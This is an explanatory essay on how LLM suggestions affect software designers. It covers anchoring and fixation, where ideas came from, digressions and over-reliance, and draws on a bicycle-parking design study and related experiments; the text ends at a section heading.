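Two designers can check every line of an LLM's data model without ever considering a different model. In the bicycle-parking study, Jackson and colleagues found that pairs who started from an LLM's reply were glad to avoid a blank page, but that the reply "anchored the design early" and the pairs left alternatives unexplored.

### How a starting point becomes the design

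A chat assistant asked for a data model usually gives a single complete answer, with tables, columns and links that fit together. These tables already look finished, whereas a partner's rough sketch has gaps that make people ask questions. Prototype designers met this problem long before LLMs. *Lost in Code Generation* (2025) recalls that people found it hard not to treat a prototype with a polished interface as the finished product. An LLM's prototype may look polished and also work, which makes the temptation stronger.

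People then start correcting the first suggestion, and *Exploration vs. Fixation* (Wen, Phung and colleagues, 2025) explains why this keeps them close to it. Suppose someone asks an image generator to make a street scene livelier, and it changes the time of day. The picture now seems roughly right, so the person accepts it and never tries putting more people in the street. Each correction improves the picture they have, but they don't see what a different one would have looked like.

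Meanwhile, starting again takes more work, as it did for the pair who had interfaces written to suit their data model. Over several prompts, Pair 14 told the LLM that the app had to run on any phone, would use React, and should be cheap to run and able to grow. To get a fresh design from a new chat, they would have had to explain all this again.

At some point it becomes sensible for a pair to keep the first design, even if they can now see a better one. In Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment, by contrast, people could have moved their estimates further from the number on the wheel without any extra work. Designers may keep a first proposal because it has narrowed their thinking or because replacing it would take too long.

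People who let an LLM write all the code (vibe coding) may commit to a design even faster. *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding* (2026) predicts, from an analysis of the tools, that they may accept the first plausible output and then find the code too much work to change. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) observed 73 people who built their own designs this way. They accepted a quarter of what the tool generated without comment, and only 3.4% of their verdicts mentioned originality. Some of those who accepted a design without comment may have been content with a good result. But as Harvard Design Magazine's *Fixation by Design* says of AI image tools, there is often no clear moment when a designer decides to go along with the first output.

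### Three tables and two architectures

Pair 14 asked the LLM to define the database tables for the bicycle app, and the reply contained *Locations*, *Reviews* and *Users*. The partners agreed that these were "the three main things" and kept them without considering others. Pair 6 instead asked for options for the server side, compared a single program with small functions run on demand, and chose the functions. Jackson and colleagues use this contrast to illustrate the risk of anchoring on the first proposed solution.

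Pair 6 also asked the LLM to recommend an architecture, but it set out the trade-offs between two options without picking one, so they had to weigh the options themselves. When pair 14 asked for a framework, the LLM recommended React Native, and they adopted it. Pair 6 might well have done the same if the LLM had recommended one of the options.

The two decisions also differ because server architectures have well-known alternatives, while an app that lists places and collects reviews from users has few obvious alternatives to a table for each. Comparing options did not make pair 6's design more inventive. It contained no creative elements, while pair 14's contained two. Someone can compare two standard architectures carefully and choose well without adding anything the brief didn't ask for.

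Only three pairs tried to get another reply from the LLM to replace the first or compare with it. Pair 6 entered similar prompts in two separate chats, pair 7 entered the same prompt again, and pair 18 cleared the conversation and started over. All three were among the 11 pairs who had the LLM generate some or all of the design, so the other eight worked with its first suggestion.

Some of these three methods are better than others at producing something different. If pair 7 repeated their prompt in the same chat, the earlier answer could still influence the new one. Pair 18 removed that influence from the chat, but they could still remember the earlier answer. Even two fresh replies may have different column names but the same basic structure, because the same model is answering the same request.

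### Would they have ended up there anyway?

To show that the LLM anchored pair 14, we would have to show that their design ended up closer to the three tables it suggested than it would have without the suggestion. The pair might have kept the tables for other reasons.

The tables may have been good enough. A conventional data model is often the right one, and other engineers will understand it quickly. Research on design contests also suggests that staying close to a good example can be a reasonable tradeoff. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) summarises the finding that contests produce better work on average, but much less original work, when entrants can see the leading submissions. If pair 14 would have kept the tables after comparing them with others, they lost nothing by skipping the comparison, but they had no way of knowing that.

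The pairs also had only 90 minutes to produce an entire design, and a second data model would have left less time for the interfaces. Eight pairs finished early, but they could not have known they would when they read the first reply.

Pairs also knew the researchers would judge their designs on completeness, which discouraged them from exploring alternatives, since a rejected alternative doesn't make a design more complete. Pair 11, who did not use the LLM for their design, thought of adding a button for reporting that a bike park had closed, a feature they knew from the review site Yelp. They dropped it as "feature creep".

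People designing without an LLM also tend to settle early. Mohanani, Ralph and colleagues (2021), in *How Templated Requirements Specifications Inhibit Creativity in Software Engineering*, recorded 21 pairs who designed a health and fitness app in 2016, long before chat assistants. Nine pairs were professional developers and 12 were postgraduate students. Each pair had an hour and a list of 25 requirements, many deliberately ill-considered or inconsistent.

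The researchers counted 1,006 instances of fixation and 298 of critical thinking. In 517 of the fixation instances, the designers accepted one of their own early ideas without discussing it. Thirteen pairs explicitly rejected ideas that departed from their first concept. The ratio of fixation to critical thinking was about the same for professionals and students, and people with more development experience tended to show more fixation (a correlation of 0.53).

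The ratio of 1,006 to 298 is a limited measure because agreeing to an idea takes a second and questioning one can take several minutes, yet each counts once. Partners who accept an idea without discussion may also both know why it is good. Every pair had the same kind of requirements, so the study doesn't show how they would have behaved with a looser brief. Still, its results make it hard to blame the LLM for early settling in itself. If designers usually stick with the first idea they like, an LLM may mainly affect which idea that is.

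Experiments outside the bicycle study come closer to a direct test. In *Timing Matters* (2025), 60 people came up with ideas to support a piece of writing. Half used an LLM from the start, and half thought of their own ideas first and used it afterwards. The average similarity between a person's ideas and the LLM's was 0.90 for those who started with the LLM and 0.65 for those who started alone, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Both groups had access to the LLM, so the most likely explanation is that one group used it before they had ideas of their own.

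The bicycle sessions lack this comparison, though the task here was writing, not software. The early users' ideas were closer to the LLM's but not significantly less varied, so a person can be anchored and still produce a mixed set of ideas.

There is evidence that anchoring affects decisions about software architecture, but that evidence concerns decisions in general rather than LLM suggestions. *Debiasing Architectural Decision-Making* (2025) reports 18 controlled experiments with 16 students and 20 practitioners, some of whom first attended a workshop on bias. Anchoring was significantly less common among those who had attended, so at least some of it is avoidable.

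### What the brief does to the first suggestion

A prompt can narrow a design by narrowing the LLM's reply. Jackson and colleagues noticed this among the five pairs who had used the LLM and whose designs contained no creative elements. Four of these pairs had given the LLM much of the requirements document and then had it generate some or all of the design. The researchers suggest that these pairs gave the LLM a fixed problem and got back a solution that matched the document very closely.

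Setting the two papers on the study side by side gives a fuller picture of the 11 pairs who generated designs.

| What the pair told the LLM about the requirements | Pairs, with the number of creative elements in each design |
|---|---|
| The whole document | Pair 1 (0), pair 2 (1), pair 6 (0), pair 9 (2), pair 18 (4) |
| The six features, or a paraphrase | Pair 7 (0), pair 13 (0), pair 14 (2), pair 16 (2) |
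| Only the goal, or an analogy | Pair 8 (2), pair 12 (4) |

Both pairs who said very little had creative elements in their designs, as did five of the nine pairs who said a lot. The other four were the only pairs without any. Pair 18, who pasted in everything, had as many creative elements as anyone. Since only two pairs said very little, the difference could easily be chance.

What a pair asked for also seems to have mattered. Pair 12 opened with a broad request for help designing an app to find secure bicycle parking, and all four of their creative elements came from the LLM's suggestions. Pair 18 asked an open question about requirements that apply across the whole system, and the LLM suggested accessibility and data protection. An LLM that has the whole document can still go beyond it if asked. The result is also somewhat circular, because an LLM that follows the document faithfully can't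 supply a creative element, even if a faithful design is what the designers wanted.

Background information doesn't always narrow what an LLM proposes. *When Context Hurts* (2026), a study of LLM agents exploring designs in teams, suggests that the information anchors agents to particular solutions, and that the effect depends on what they would have done without it. Agents that would have explored freely explore less, but agents that would all have given the same default answer benefit because the information pulls them towards something else. A detailed brief about bicycles might similarly draw an LLM away from a generic parking app.

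### "Might" and "shall"

The designers had also read the brief, and the wording of a brief can narrow people's designs even without an LLM. Mohanani, Turhan and Ralph (2019) tested this in *Requirements Framing Affects Design Creativity*, using the 25 items for a health and fitness app that they later gave to the 21 pairs. In the first of two experiments, 42 postgraduate students each had an hour to design the app on paper. Half received the items worded as ideas, such as "The system might measure calorie intake". The other half received them in the same order but worded as requirements, with "shall" instead of "might".

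Two judges scored the shuffled designs from 1 to 5 without knowing which list each designer had received. Of the 21 people who received ideas, 12 scored 4 or 5 for originality, compared with one of the 21 who received requirements. The ideas group averaged 3.43 for originality and the requirements group 2.67. The requirements group did better on practicality, averaging 3.48 against 2.52.

In the second experiment, 34 students in Finland received either the ideas or a list of requirements sorted into five levels of priority. Those with the sorted list averaged 2.06 for originality and 3.12 for practicality, while those with the ideas averaged 3.06 and 1.94. In both experiments, changing a few words or adding priorities lowered originality and raised practicality. A team that wants a conventional app might be happy with that tradeoff.

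Mohanani and colleagues suspect that people who see the word "requirement" assume the problem is already well understood, and so fixate on the list. Their data only partly support this. Participants given "requirements" did rate the list as more important in guiding their designs. But controlling for these ratings barely weakened the correlation between wording and originality (from −0.43 to −0.40). If fixation on the list caused the loss of originality, the correlation should have weakened more. A single rating is a crude measure of fixation, though, so the effect of the wording is much better established than the reason for it.

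The bicycle brief had a fixed list of features and detailed pictures of the screens. The pictures may have mattered as much as the list, because earlier design research, cited in *Inkspire* (2025), found that detailed images cause more fixation than rough sketches. Jackson and colleagues compare their four pairs with the students who received requirements. The comparison is reasonable as a hypothesis, but those students read the list themselves, and neither study tested giving an LLM the list with "might" in place of "shall".

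### Yelp came first

Designers also bring their own first suggestions. Fourteen of the 18 bicycle pairs compared the app with an existing one, and six mentioned Yelp in the first five minutes, which sometimes influenced their later design. Designers with Yelp in mind are already thinking of places, reviews and users, so if they ask an LLM for a data model and get a table for each, it will look obviously right. The reply may have anchored them, or only confirmed an anchor they already had.

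Mohanani and colleagues saw much the same in 21 pairs of designers. They gave the pairs no examples, but in 79 instances, across 19 pairs, designers took a feature from an app they knew without discussing it. One designer suggested integrating Spotify, as another fitness app did, and their partner replied, "We should do exactly that".

An analogy can also help. Pair 10 worried that riders would leave the app for a map and never come back to write a review. They remembered that the taxi app Lyft sends its riders a reminder, and added one to their design. Analogies seem to help when people use them to solve a problem they have noticed, rather than copying their features wholesale. The same is probably true of LLM suggestions.

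### An experiment with an image generator

The best-known controlled evidence on generative AI and fixation comes from a drawing experiment. In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024) asked 60 people with some visual design experience to sketch as many different chatbot avatars as they could in 20 minutes. Everyone first saw the same example, a friendly robot with 14 distinctive features such as an antenna, a gripper and a heart. The researchers then randomly split participants into three equal groups. One had no further help, one could use Google's image search, and one could use the image generator Midjourney.

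Two raters who did not know the experiment's purpose measured fixation by counting how many of the robot's 14 features appeared in each sketch. The researchers also counted each person's sketches. To measure variety and originality, the raters sorted all 277 sketches into 83 clusters of similar designs. A person's sketches counted as more varied if they fell into more clusters, and a sketch counted as more original if fewer other people had drawn one in its cluster.

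People with Midjourney copied more of the example. In the researchers' statistical model, a typical sketch had about 3.3 of the 14 features with no help, 4.6 with image search and 4.9 with Midjourney. The evidence that Midjourney raised fixation was extremely strong, with a Bayes factor of 124 (over 100 counts as extreme). The evidence on the other measures was weaker, with a 76% probability that Midjourney reduced the number of sketches and an 86% probability that it reduced variety. Originality probably fell as well, but by only about 0.03 on a 0-to-1 scale, which the researchers call negligible.

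Image search raised fixation almost as much as Midjourney did, and the difference between them is small compared with the uncertainty in both estimates. The experiment is therefore better evidence about looking at pictures while designing than about AI in particular. The first proposal participants saw was the researchers' robot, so the experiment also doesn't measure anchoring on an AI's first suggestion. It found that Midjourney did not help participants get away from the robot.

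The wording of the prompts may explain why 44% of the images were humanoid robots much like the example. Of the 117 prompts, 52 contained a word from the brief, such as "kind" or "caring", and 67 contained "robot", "chatbot" or "chatbox". One participant's first prompt was "kind loving caring robot". Like the pairs who pasted the bicycle requirements into a chat, these people described the task in the words they had been given and got back something close to what they already had.

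When the images generated just before a sketch shared more features with the example, the sketch also tended to share more (a correlation of 0.56). Some participants said they had copied the images. But a person who is thinking about robots will both ask for images of robots and draw them, so the images may not have caused all of the resemblance.

Some participants moved away from the robot but fixated on Midjourney's images instead. One entered "goddess", sketched a woman's face, and then drew two more sketches that closely resembled the images on the screen. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues call this "fixation displacement", and their evidence for it is a handful of cases. It is closer to anchoring on an LLM's proposal than their main result is, but their scores don't capture it because a woman's face has few of the robot's features.

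### From sketches to software

There are good reasons to doubt that these results carry over to two people designing software. Participants drew alone, with no partner to object. They were asked for many different ideas, whereas the bicycle pairs needed one design that worked. Familiar solutions, a weakness in an avatar, are often useful in software, where a standard login service may be safer than an original one. Software designers can also test a data model against a list of features, as many of the bicycle pairs did, but someone drawing a robot has no comparable way to find out that its antenna is a mistake.

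In other ways, fixation may be worse in software design. Each sketch was separate, so participants who disliked one could start another without losing anything. The parts of a software design depend on one another, so the first one is hard to replace later. Midjourney also returned four images for each prompt, while a chat assistant usually returns one data model. If people fixated even with four images to compare, a pair given a single data model may be more likely to do so.

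Later experiments with other tools and tasks have had conflicting results. *Inkspire* describes the findings on generative AI and fixation as contradictory. *Evaluating the impact of AIGC-Supported design ideation on Designers’ cognitive load* (2026) finds that, under controlled conditions, generative AI helps designers most early on, when they are trying to come up with many ideas. It also made their work more novel and detailed when they developed an idea further.

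Part of the disagreement may come from how a tool presents its suggestions. Wen and colleagues had 24 people make posters with ChatGPT and with a tool the researchers had built, which shows a grid of ideas from distant fields before it generates any image. People made more novel and more varied images with the grid. *Focus Gen* (Choi, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes another such tool, which generates a separate image for each of many simulated audience members. Interviews with 16 creative professionals suggested that it helped them overcome fixation. Neither result shows how these people would have done without AI, but Wen and colleagues' comparison suggests that people settle sooner when the first thing they see is a finished answer.

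## When does a suggestion help, and when does it waste time?

In the bicycle-parking sessions, one pair took four new features from the LLM's replies, while another sent many prompts to repair a diagram and then gave up. Jackson and colleagues provide better evidence on help than on wasted time, because they traced every creative element in the designs to its source but described wasted effort only through examples.

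### Where the new ideas came from

The 18 designs contained 29 creative elements. Jackson and colleagues trace 15 of them to the designers and nine directly to the LLM. In four more, the LLM elaborated an idea the designers already had, and one was a spark. In the paper's text, three pairs took ideas directly from the LLM, but its table lists four (pairs 8, 9, 12 and 18). The table is more reliable because its entries match the paper's list of elements.

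Eight of the designers' 15 ideas came from knowledge or experience. Pair 10 liked to generalise, so they designed the database for several universities, although the brief concerned one campus. A member of pair 11 imagined coming back for a bicycle and wanting to go straight to the pin, so the pair put a link to it on the home screen. Pair 4 got an idea from the brief's ambiguous request for "crowdsourced" reviews. It meant reviews by the app's users, but one partner wondered whether it meant reviews from all over the internet. The pair decided to include both and added a service to collect reviews from Google.

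Pair 12 took more ideas directly from the LLM than any other pair. They followed up on the replies to their broad first request and kept four features that the brief did not mention: tracking how full each bike park is, moderating content, voting reviews up or down, and showing how accessible each bike park is. The broad request probably also made extra work, since the pair had to delete material about parking that went beyond the requirements.

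A fairly specific prompt can still bring in something new. Pair 8 got something new by asking for a parking lot's data model, and pair 18 did by asking for system-wide requirements and "fitness functions", which are automatic checks that a system still meets a goal such as speed. The brief didn't already contain the answer to either request. Pair 9 are an exception, because they gave the LLM the brief and still got two new ideas.

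Pair 2 used the LLM to elaborate an idea that came from their own conversation. One partner, used to thinking about cost at work, raised the expense of running the app on a cloud service. The other suggested that the city should pay, and that the app would then need to collect figures for the city. They then asked the LLM for usage metrics and put them in the design.

The one spark came from pair 18. The pair had asked for a design document that used cloud services, and the reply mentioned Amazon's S3 service as a place to store photographs. One partner then thought of adding a content delivery network, a set of servers in many places that keep copies of files so people can download them from nearby. Neither the conversation nor any LLM reply had mentioned one. The idea presumably came from the partner's own experience, so the same reply would not have sparked it in someone who had never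 heard of one.

One spark in 18 sessions is probably an undercount. The researchers counted a spark only if it led to something in the finished document that was new relative to the brief, and they credited each element to a single source. In the companion paper, Jackson and colleagues report that pair 10 decided to generalise part of their design while reflecting on an LLM reply, but in the creativity paper they attribute the pair's generalisations to experience. If these are the same decision, it was arguably a second spark.

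### Did the LLM add ideas or replace them?

The LLM contributed to 14 of the 29 elements, but these were spread very unevenly across the roles that pairs gave it.

| Role of the LLM | Pairs | Elements from people | Elaborated or sparked by the LLM | Directly from the LLM | Elements per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Look up information | 5 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Generate parts of the design | 8 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 1.6 |
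| Produce the whole design | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.3 |

The seven pairs who wrote their own designs thought of all 12 of their elements themselves. Among the 11 pairs who had the LLM generate some or all of the design, only three of 17 elements came from people alone. The number of elements per pair hardly differed between the groups, so the LLM's role seems to have affected where ideas came from much more than how many there were.

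One explanation is that an LLM's ideas replace ideas the designers would have had. A pair with a ready list of features may not stop to imagine looking for their own bicycle. Another is that people with plenty of ideas see less need to ask for a design. We can't separate these explanations using the counts, because the pairs chose how to use the LLM. With so few pairs, the averages could also easily have come out differently. Pair 10 alone accounts for four of the nine elements in the second row.

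The counts also can't show that using an LLM makes designs less creative. Both pairs who worked without one had creative elements in their designs, but so did 13 of the 18 pairs overall. If using the LLM made no difference, two pairs picked at random would both have creative elements about half the time (in 78 of the 153 possible choices of two pairs).

A controlled experiment with pairs is a fairer comparison, though it was not about software design. *Exploring the impact of AI features on collaborative creativity* (2025) put 36 people in pairs and tested a digital collaboration tool with and without AI features for generating, making sense of and choosing between ideas. Pairs with the AI features tended to have more novel but less appropriate ideas, though the differences were not statistically significant and are a hint of a tradeoff at most. Jackson and colleagues would not have detected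 such a tradeoff, because they counted only ideas that passed their test of value, and inappropriate ideas fail it.

### Ordinary ideas, and the same problem

Most of the ideas that came directly from the LLM were common features, such as content moderation. Three of the nine were the same idea, tracking how full a bike park is, an idea pair 3 had without an LLM. The designers' own ideas, which included a profanity checker and a cache for photographs, weren't much more unusual. Jackson and colleagues judge that none of the 29 was groundbreaking. But a common feature is still worth suggesting if the designers have forgotten it, and an LLM can list the usual features of an app like this one in seconds.

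This kind of help may matter less when the task is specialised. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, 2026) describes ten workshops in which 54 people listed the harms that a planned AI system might cause. AI assistance improved the results for a chatbot companion but not for a system that allocates donated kidneys, possibly because an LLM's general knowledge covers chatbots much better than the details of transplant medicine. A bicycle-parking app is closer to the chatbot because it resembles many existing apps, so the bicycle sessions may overstate how often an LLM has something useful to add.

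Jackson and colleagues never saw the LLM change how a pair understood the problem. Pair 3 did this on their own when they set aside the feature list and asked what a cyclist wants. An LLM reply could lead a pair to add requirements, as it did when pair 18 added accessibility, but they were still designing the same app. The line between adding a requirement and rethinking the problem is not sharp, since making an app accessible changes who can use it.

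It is also unclear whether the LLM could not reframe the problem or the pairs seldom asked it to. Only five pairs used it to explore the problem. Their questions could be narrow, such as how many users to expect, and nobody is reported to have asked what was wrong with the brief.

### Omissions, routine work and spare time

Suggestions also helped without adding to the count of creative elements. A member of pair 2 said of the LLM that "it caught some stuff I missed". Pair 1 noticed that a reply depended on some functionality that the core features needed, which helped them settle the app's scope. Pair 17 realised they could use the Google Maps API instead of "re-inventing the wheel". In each case the partners compared a reply with their own design and learned something from the difference.

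Sometimes a suggestion let a pair skip a discussion. Pair 7 asked the LLM to add a user's earlier searches to their data model, and it stored them as a list of text entries. They read this, agreed and moved on. Pair 2 ended up with nearly the same design for their *LocationSearch* table, but only after debating it and looking at Google Maps. Pair 7 finished sooner because the first suggestion happened to be good, though they know less than pair 2 about why the design is right.

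Pairs also handed routine work to the LLM, such as writing out interface definitions. A member of pair 18 said it got the "busy work out of the way" and left more time to discuss whether the design made sense and how to refine it. Jackson and colleagues conclude that automating routine design can free people to think more deeply. They base this on what participants said and how the sessions looked, and did not measure how long pairs spent on each kind of work. They also ask whether the spare time goes into deeper thought or is filled by other tasks.

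Surveys of working developers support the claim that AI removes routine work. In *Impacts of Generative AI on Agile Teams' Productivity* (2026), about 82% of participants reported working faster and doing fewer repetitive tasks, and the main benefit they named was having to do less work to find information and piece it together. Some were dissatisfied with the tools on complex work, such as connecting systems. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), many developers said that AI let them do the same work faster, and one valued it in design because it "quickly generates multiple ideas" with their pros and cons.

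The second half of the claim is more doubtful, because checking the output takes up some of the saved effort. Another developer in that study drafted a 90-page document in 20 minutes and finished it, including review, in two days instead of two weeks. Nearly all of those two days came after the draft. *The Illusion of Relief* (2026) draws on earlier research to suggest that generative AI may shift mental work from doing a task to supervising and verifying it, more than it reduces that work.

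In design, this shift from writing to checking isn't necessarily a loss. The pairs who found omissions found them while checking. People have to think about an LLM's data model to read it critically, but not to type it out. The benefit disappears if they use the saved time to finish early instead of checking.

### Good ideas that nobody wrote down

People can welcome a good suggestion and still not use it. In its first reply to pair 10, the LLM suggested letting users share their reviews and favourite bike parks. One partner said, "Social sharing. Oh, that's good. I like that", but the feature never reached their design. The same happened to people's own ideas. Early in their session, pair 18 agreed that the app would "definitely" need a filter for inappropriate comments, then never mentioned it again.

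Pairs 9 and 12 had features of this kind in their finished designs, and both got the idea from the LLM. Both pairs had the LLM generate some or all of the design, so a suggested feature could stay in the text unless somebody removed it, whereas Pair 10 wrote their design document by hand and had to add every feature themselves. This may partly explain why the LLM's ideas appear only in designs that it helped generate. If so, the count of creative elements measures what pairs kept as well as what they thought of.

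Dropping an idea is often the right choice. A team with a deadline has to reject many reasonable ideas, as pair 11 did with their button for reporting a closed bike park. Pair 18, however, wanted their filter but forgot about it. A written list of ideas to return to would probably have saved it.

### A reopened question and a stubborn diagram

The clearest digression in the study concerned user accounts. Pair 7 had already agreed that the app would have them, but when an LLM reply mentioned user accounts, the partners started discussing them again. Jackson and colleagues call this unnecessary, since accounts are a well-solved problem and were not essential to the task.

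The LLM may not have been the only cause. Pair 7 worked entirely in the chat, so they had no separate document for recording their decisions. They were also one of the two pairs the researchers had matched, and strangers may reopen questions more often, with or without an LLM.

Pair 18 asked for help with the architecture and got a reply that combined AWS Cognito, an Amazon service for managing sign-ins, with Firebase, a set of app services from Google. A small app gains little from using two cloud providers, and the team would have to manage accounts, bills and security settings with both. The pair ignored the suggestion and designed an architecture with one provider. No pair's final design contained needless complexity of this kind, so Pair 18 lost only the time it took to read and reject the reply.

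Their other problem took longer. They wanted the LLM to write an architecture diagram in the C4 style, which shows a system at several levels of detail, using a text format that the program Structurizr turns into a picture. The LLM kept returning invalid text, and the pair gave up after many prompts to correct it. They probably persisted because each reply looked one correction away from working. Redrawing the diagram by hand, as pair 16 did with theirs, might have been quicker and would have made them look at the design again. This is also the problem most likely to have faded since the sessions, because newer models are much better at writing valid code than GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

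Pair 18 lost time to the LLM, even though one member praised it for removing busy work. Neither the time saved nor the time lost was measured, so nobody can say whether the pair saved time overall.

Jackson and colleagues mention "unproductive digressions" in their abstract but describe only one, pair 7's. Pair 18's diagram, which they report as a downside of repeated prompting, could count as a second. They do not say how long either lasted, or whether they looked for digressions as systematically as they looked for creative elements. The study therefore shows that an LLM's reply can set off a digression, but not how often this happens or how much time it takes.

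### Telling a useful detour from a digression

Pair 2's check of the location interface is harder to classify. They doubted that an interface based on coordinates would work, tested it against the requirements and found that it would. They spent some time on this and changed nothing.

This discussion did not change the design, but the pair learned from it that the interface suited the way people would use the app. If only discussions that changed the design counted as useful, every check that found no fault would be a digression.

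The time people spend away from the design is no better a measure of wasted time. Olson, Olson and colleagues found that groups in design meetings spent only 40% of their time discussing the design directly. They spent another 30% taking stock through walkthroughs and summaries, as pair 2 were doing, and about 20% on coordination.

*Ideas, subjects, and cycles as lenses for understanding the software design process* (2010) studied three pairs of professional designers and found that they often considered two subjects at a time and rotated through subjects to develop them. Returning to an earlier subject is therefore not a bad sign in itself.

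It is better to judge a detour by what the partners knew when the discussion began. A detour is useful if the LLM's output raised a question that was still open and at least one possible answer would have changed the design. It is a digression if no answer would have changed the design, or if the partners had already answered the question and the output gave them no new fact, constraint or option.

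By this test, pair 2's check was useful, because they did not yet know whether the interface would work and would have had to change it if it didn't. Pair 7's discussion was a digression, because they had already settled the question and, as far as the published description shows, the reply only mentioned accounts. Pair 18's diagram is a mixed case. It belonged in the document they had to produce, so the first attempts were ordinary work, but the later ones could change only how the design was drawn.

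Even a useful question can take more time to answer than it saves. Suppose pair 2 thought there was a one in five chance that the interface was wrong, and that correcting it later would take an hour. Checking now would save them 12 minutes on average, so a five-minute check would be worthwhile and a half-hour check would not. If a question is already settled, the chance of a different answer is close to zero, so almost no time should go into checking it. Designers can't calculate this exactly, but they can consider how likely the answer is to change and how long a mistake would take to correct.

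Researchers could keep the outcome of a discussion from influencing the test by showing coders the transcript and prompt log only up to the moment the discussion begins. Two coders could separately decide whether the question was open and whether an answer could change the design, then compare their judgements.

The hardest thing to judge would be whether a question was really settled. Partners may say they agree while having different things in mind, or one may give way without being convinced. *AI as Friction for Reflection Support in Ideation* (2026) asks whether AI could help groups by revealing these hidden differences, but leaves open how much friction is productive and how to tell. Pair 7's second discussion was worth having if it exposed a disagreement that the first had covered up, but the published account doesn't suggest that it did.

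### What an interruption does to the work that follows

A digression may do harm beyond the time it takes up. In *How Do Interruptions During Designing Affect Design Cognition?*, Gero, Jiang and colleagues (2015) asked 14 pairs of computer science students to design three simple algorithms, with 45 minutes for each. They left the first session uninterrupted, but in each of the other two they interrupted the pair twice with ten small unrelated tasks, such as mental arithmetic and counting the squares in a figure. They then sorted what the students said and drew into steps such as proposing a solution, revising it and evaluating it.

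Evaluation took up about half the share of steps in the interrupted sessions that it did in the uninterrupted one, while revising the solution took up nearly twice the share. Gero and colleagues think the students made up for the interruptions by concentrating on producing a solution, and so scrutinised it less. If a digression has the same effect, a pair who have just spent ten minutes on user accounts may read the next LLM reply less critically and be more likely to miss a mistake.

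This evidence is indirect. The interruptions had nothing to do with the design, whereas an LLM reply about user accounts at least keeps the partners thinking about their app. The uninterrupted session also always came first and involved a different algorithm, so practice, tiredness or the task itself could explain some of the difference. The two interrupted sessions gave similar results, which makes a steady effect of practice less likely but doesn't rule out a change after the first session.

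## When do designers leave too much to the LLM?

Designers leave too much to an LLM when their own judgement would have led to a better result, however much or little they hand over. Pair 9 in the bicycle-parking study had the LLM write their whole design document, but they kept adding context and asking for revisions, so they may have relied on it sensibly. A designer who asks only one question might still rely on it too much, by believing a wrong answer and building on it for a month.

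### Whose judgement is better?

Suppose two designers have to choose a database for the bicycle app. They know little about databases and would choose well six times in ten, while the LLM would choose well eight times in ten. They are right to leave the choice to the LLM, even though it will sometimes be wrong. Then they have to decide whether to list the racks in a courtyard that the university locks at night. They have parked there for years, and the LLM has no information about the courtyard. If they accept its answer without thinking, they over-rely on it.

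Nobody has numbers like these for a real design session, because researchers can see what a pair accepted but not what the pair would have decided alone. They usually look at things that are easier to observe, such as whether people checked a reply or later undid what they had accepted.

People can also rely on an LLM too little. One programmer whom Zhou and colleagues observed got a faulty answer from ChatGPT while debugging. When it later gave him the correct one, he dismissed it because it seemed to be "just providing the same thing again". A warning to trust LLMs less would not have helped him.

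The comparison also changes as models improve. In 2023, a professional designer could probably beat GPT-3.5 Turbo on many questions where a current model would do better than the designer. More delegation is justified now, but mainly on questions where the model has the information it needs, and it won't have information about the courtyard unless somebody provides it.

### Asking the LLM to decide

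Three of the bicycle pairs tried to have the LLM make an entire decision for them. Pair 14 adopted the LLM's choice of React Native, but they had set the criteria themselves, asking for a framework that was widely supported, easy to learn and independent of the type of phone. React Native, which lets developers write one program for both iPhones and Android phones, meets all of these, so the pair's choice looks more like justified reliance than over-reliance. Still, they did not compare it with a rival such as Google's Flutter, and whether they would have chosen better alone depends on how much they knew about such frameworks.

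Pair 6 asked the LLM for a decision about the server side and got trade-offs instead. They were one of the four novice pairs, in which both partners had less than three years of professional experience. Novices can gain the most from an LLM's advice but are the least able to tell when it is wrong.

Even so, the novices checked replies as carefully as the experienced designers did. Pair 13 asked for tests describing how the app should behave, judged them "not useful" and wrote their own. Jackson and colleagues offer three possible reasons why these novices were more careful than those in studies of coding. The sample was small, designers may think that high-level design matters more than "simple programming", and developers may distrust LLMs more when designing than when coding. If the second reason is right, people will probably check smaller decisions less carefully, including the many that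 a coding agent makes.

Some pairs also used the LLM to check their work. A member of pair 6 called it "good as a verification", and participants said it made them more confident in their designs. But pair 6 had also used the LLM to generate parts of their design, so the check was not independent. Confidence can rise while quality falls. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *Waypoint*, cite a study in which people who wrote code with an AI assistant introduced more security vulnerabilities but rated their code as more secure.

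### Fourteen programmers and their biases

Zhou and colleagues looked for poor judgement directly. They watched seven students and seven professionals each program for an hour while thinking aloud, then interviewed them for 15 to 20 minutes. The programmers worked on their own projects and used whichever LLM they liked, most often ChatGPT. The researchers divided the recordings into 2,013 actions, such as reading a file, editing code or writing a prompt, and found that 808 of them involved an LLM.

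To label the actions, the researchers and a cognitive psychologist went through 239 named biases, kept the 90 that could affect someone programming with an LLM, and grouped these into 15 categories. Two researchers then assigned the categories to actions and discussed their choices until they agreed.

They linked 456 of the 808 LLM actions, or 56.4%, to at least one bias. For the 1,205 actions without an LLM, their counts give 527, or 43.7%. (The paper's abstract instead gives 56.4% as the share of biased actions that involved an LLM, but the counts make that share 46.4%.) Three of the categories bear most closely on over-reliance and anchoring:

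| Category | What it means | LLM actions | Later reversed | Programmers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant gratification | Taking a quick result despite its later costs | 156 | 46 (29.5%) | 13 |
| Suggester preference | Favouring a suggestion because it comes from an automated source | 102 | 22 (21.5%) | 10 |
| Fixation | Keeping to a first assumption despite new evidence | 76 | 33 (43.4%) | 7 |
| All LLM actions | | 808 | 238 (29.5%) | 14 |

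Instant gratification was the most common category. One programmer pasted page-styling code from ChatGPT even though he was "not sure" it would work. The code overwrote his existing styles and broke the page, so he had to go back to ChatGPT to restore them.

In an example of suggester preference, another programmer building a dashboard "did not want to deal with HTML", the language of web pages. He asked ChatGPT for a complete solution in Python and copied it without reading it. When it failed, he did the same with another LLM tool, Phind, and had a version without errors after seven minutes.

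In the example of fixation, a programmer copied ChatGPT's code for reading a file and got an error. She blamed the software environment and ran duplicates of the code several times before she noticed that the file path was wrong.

### What "biased" means here

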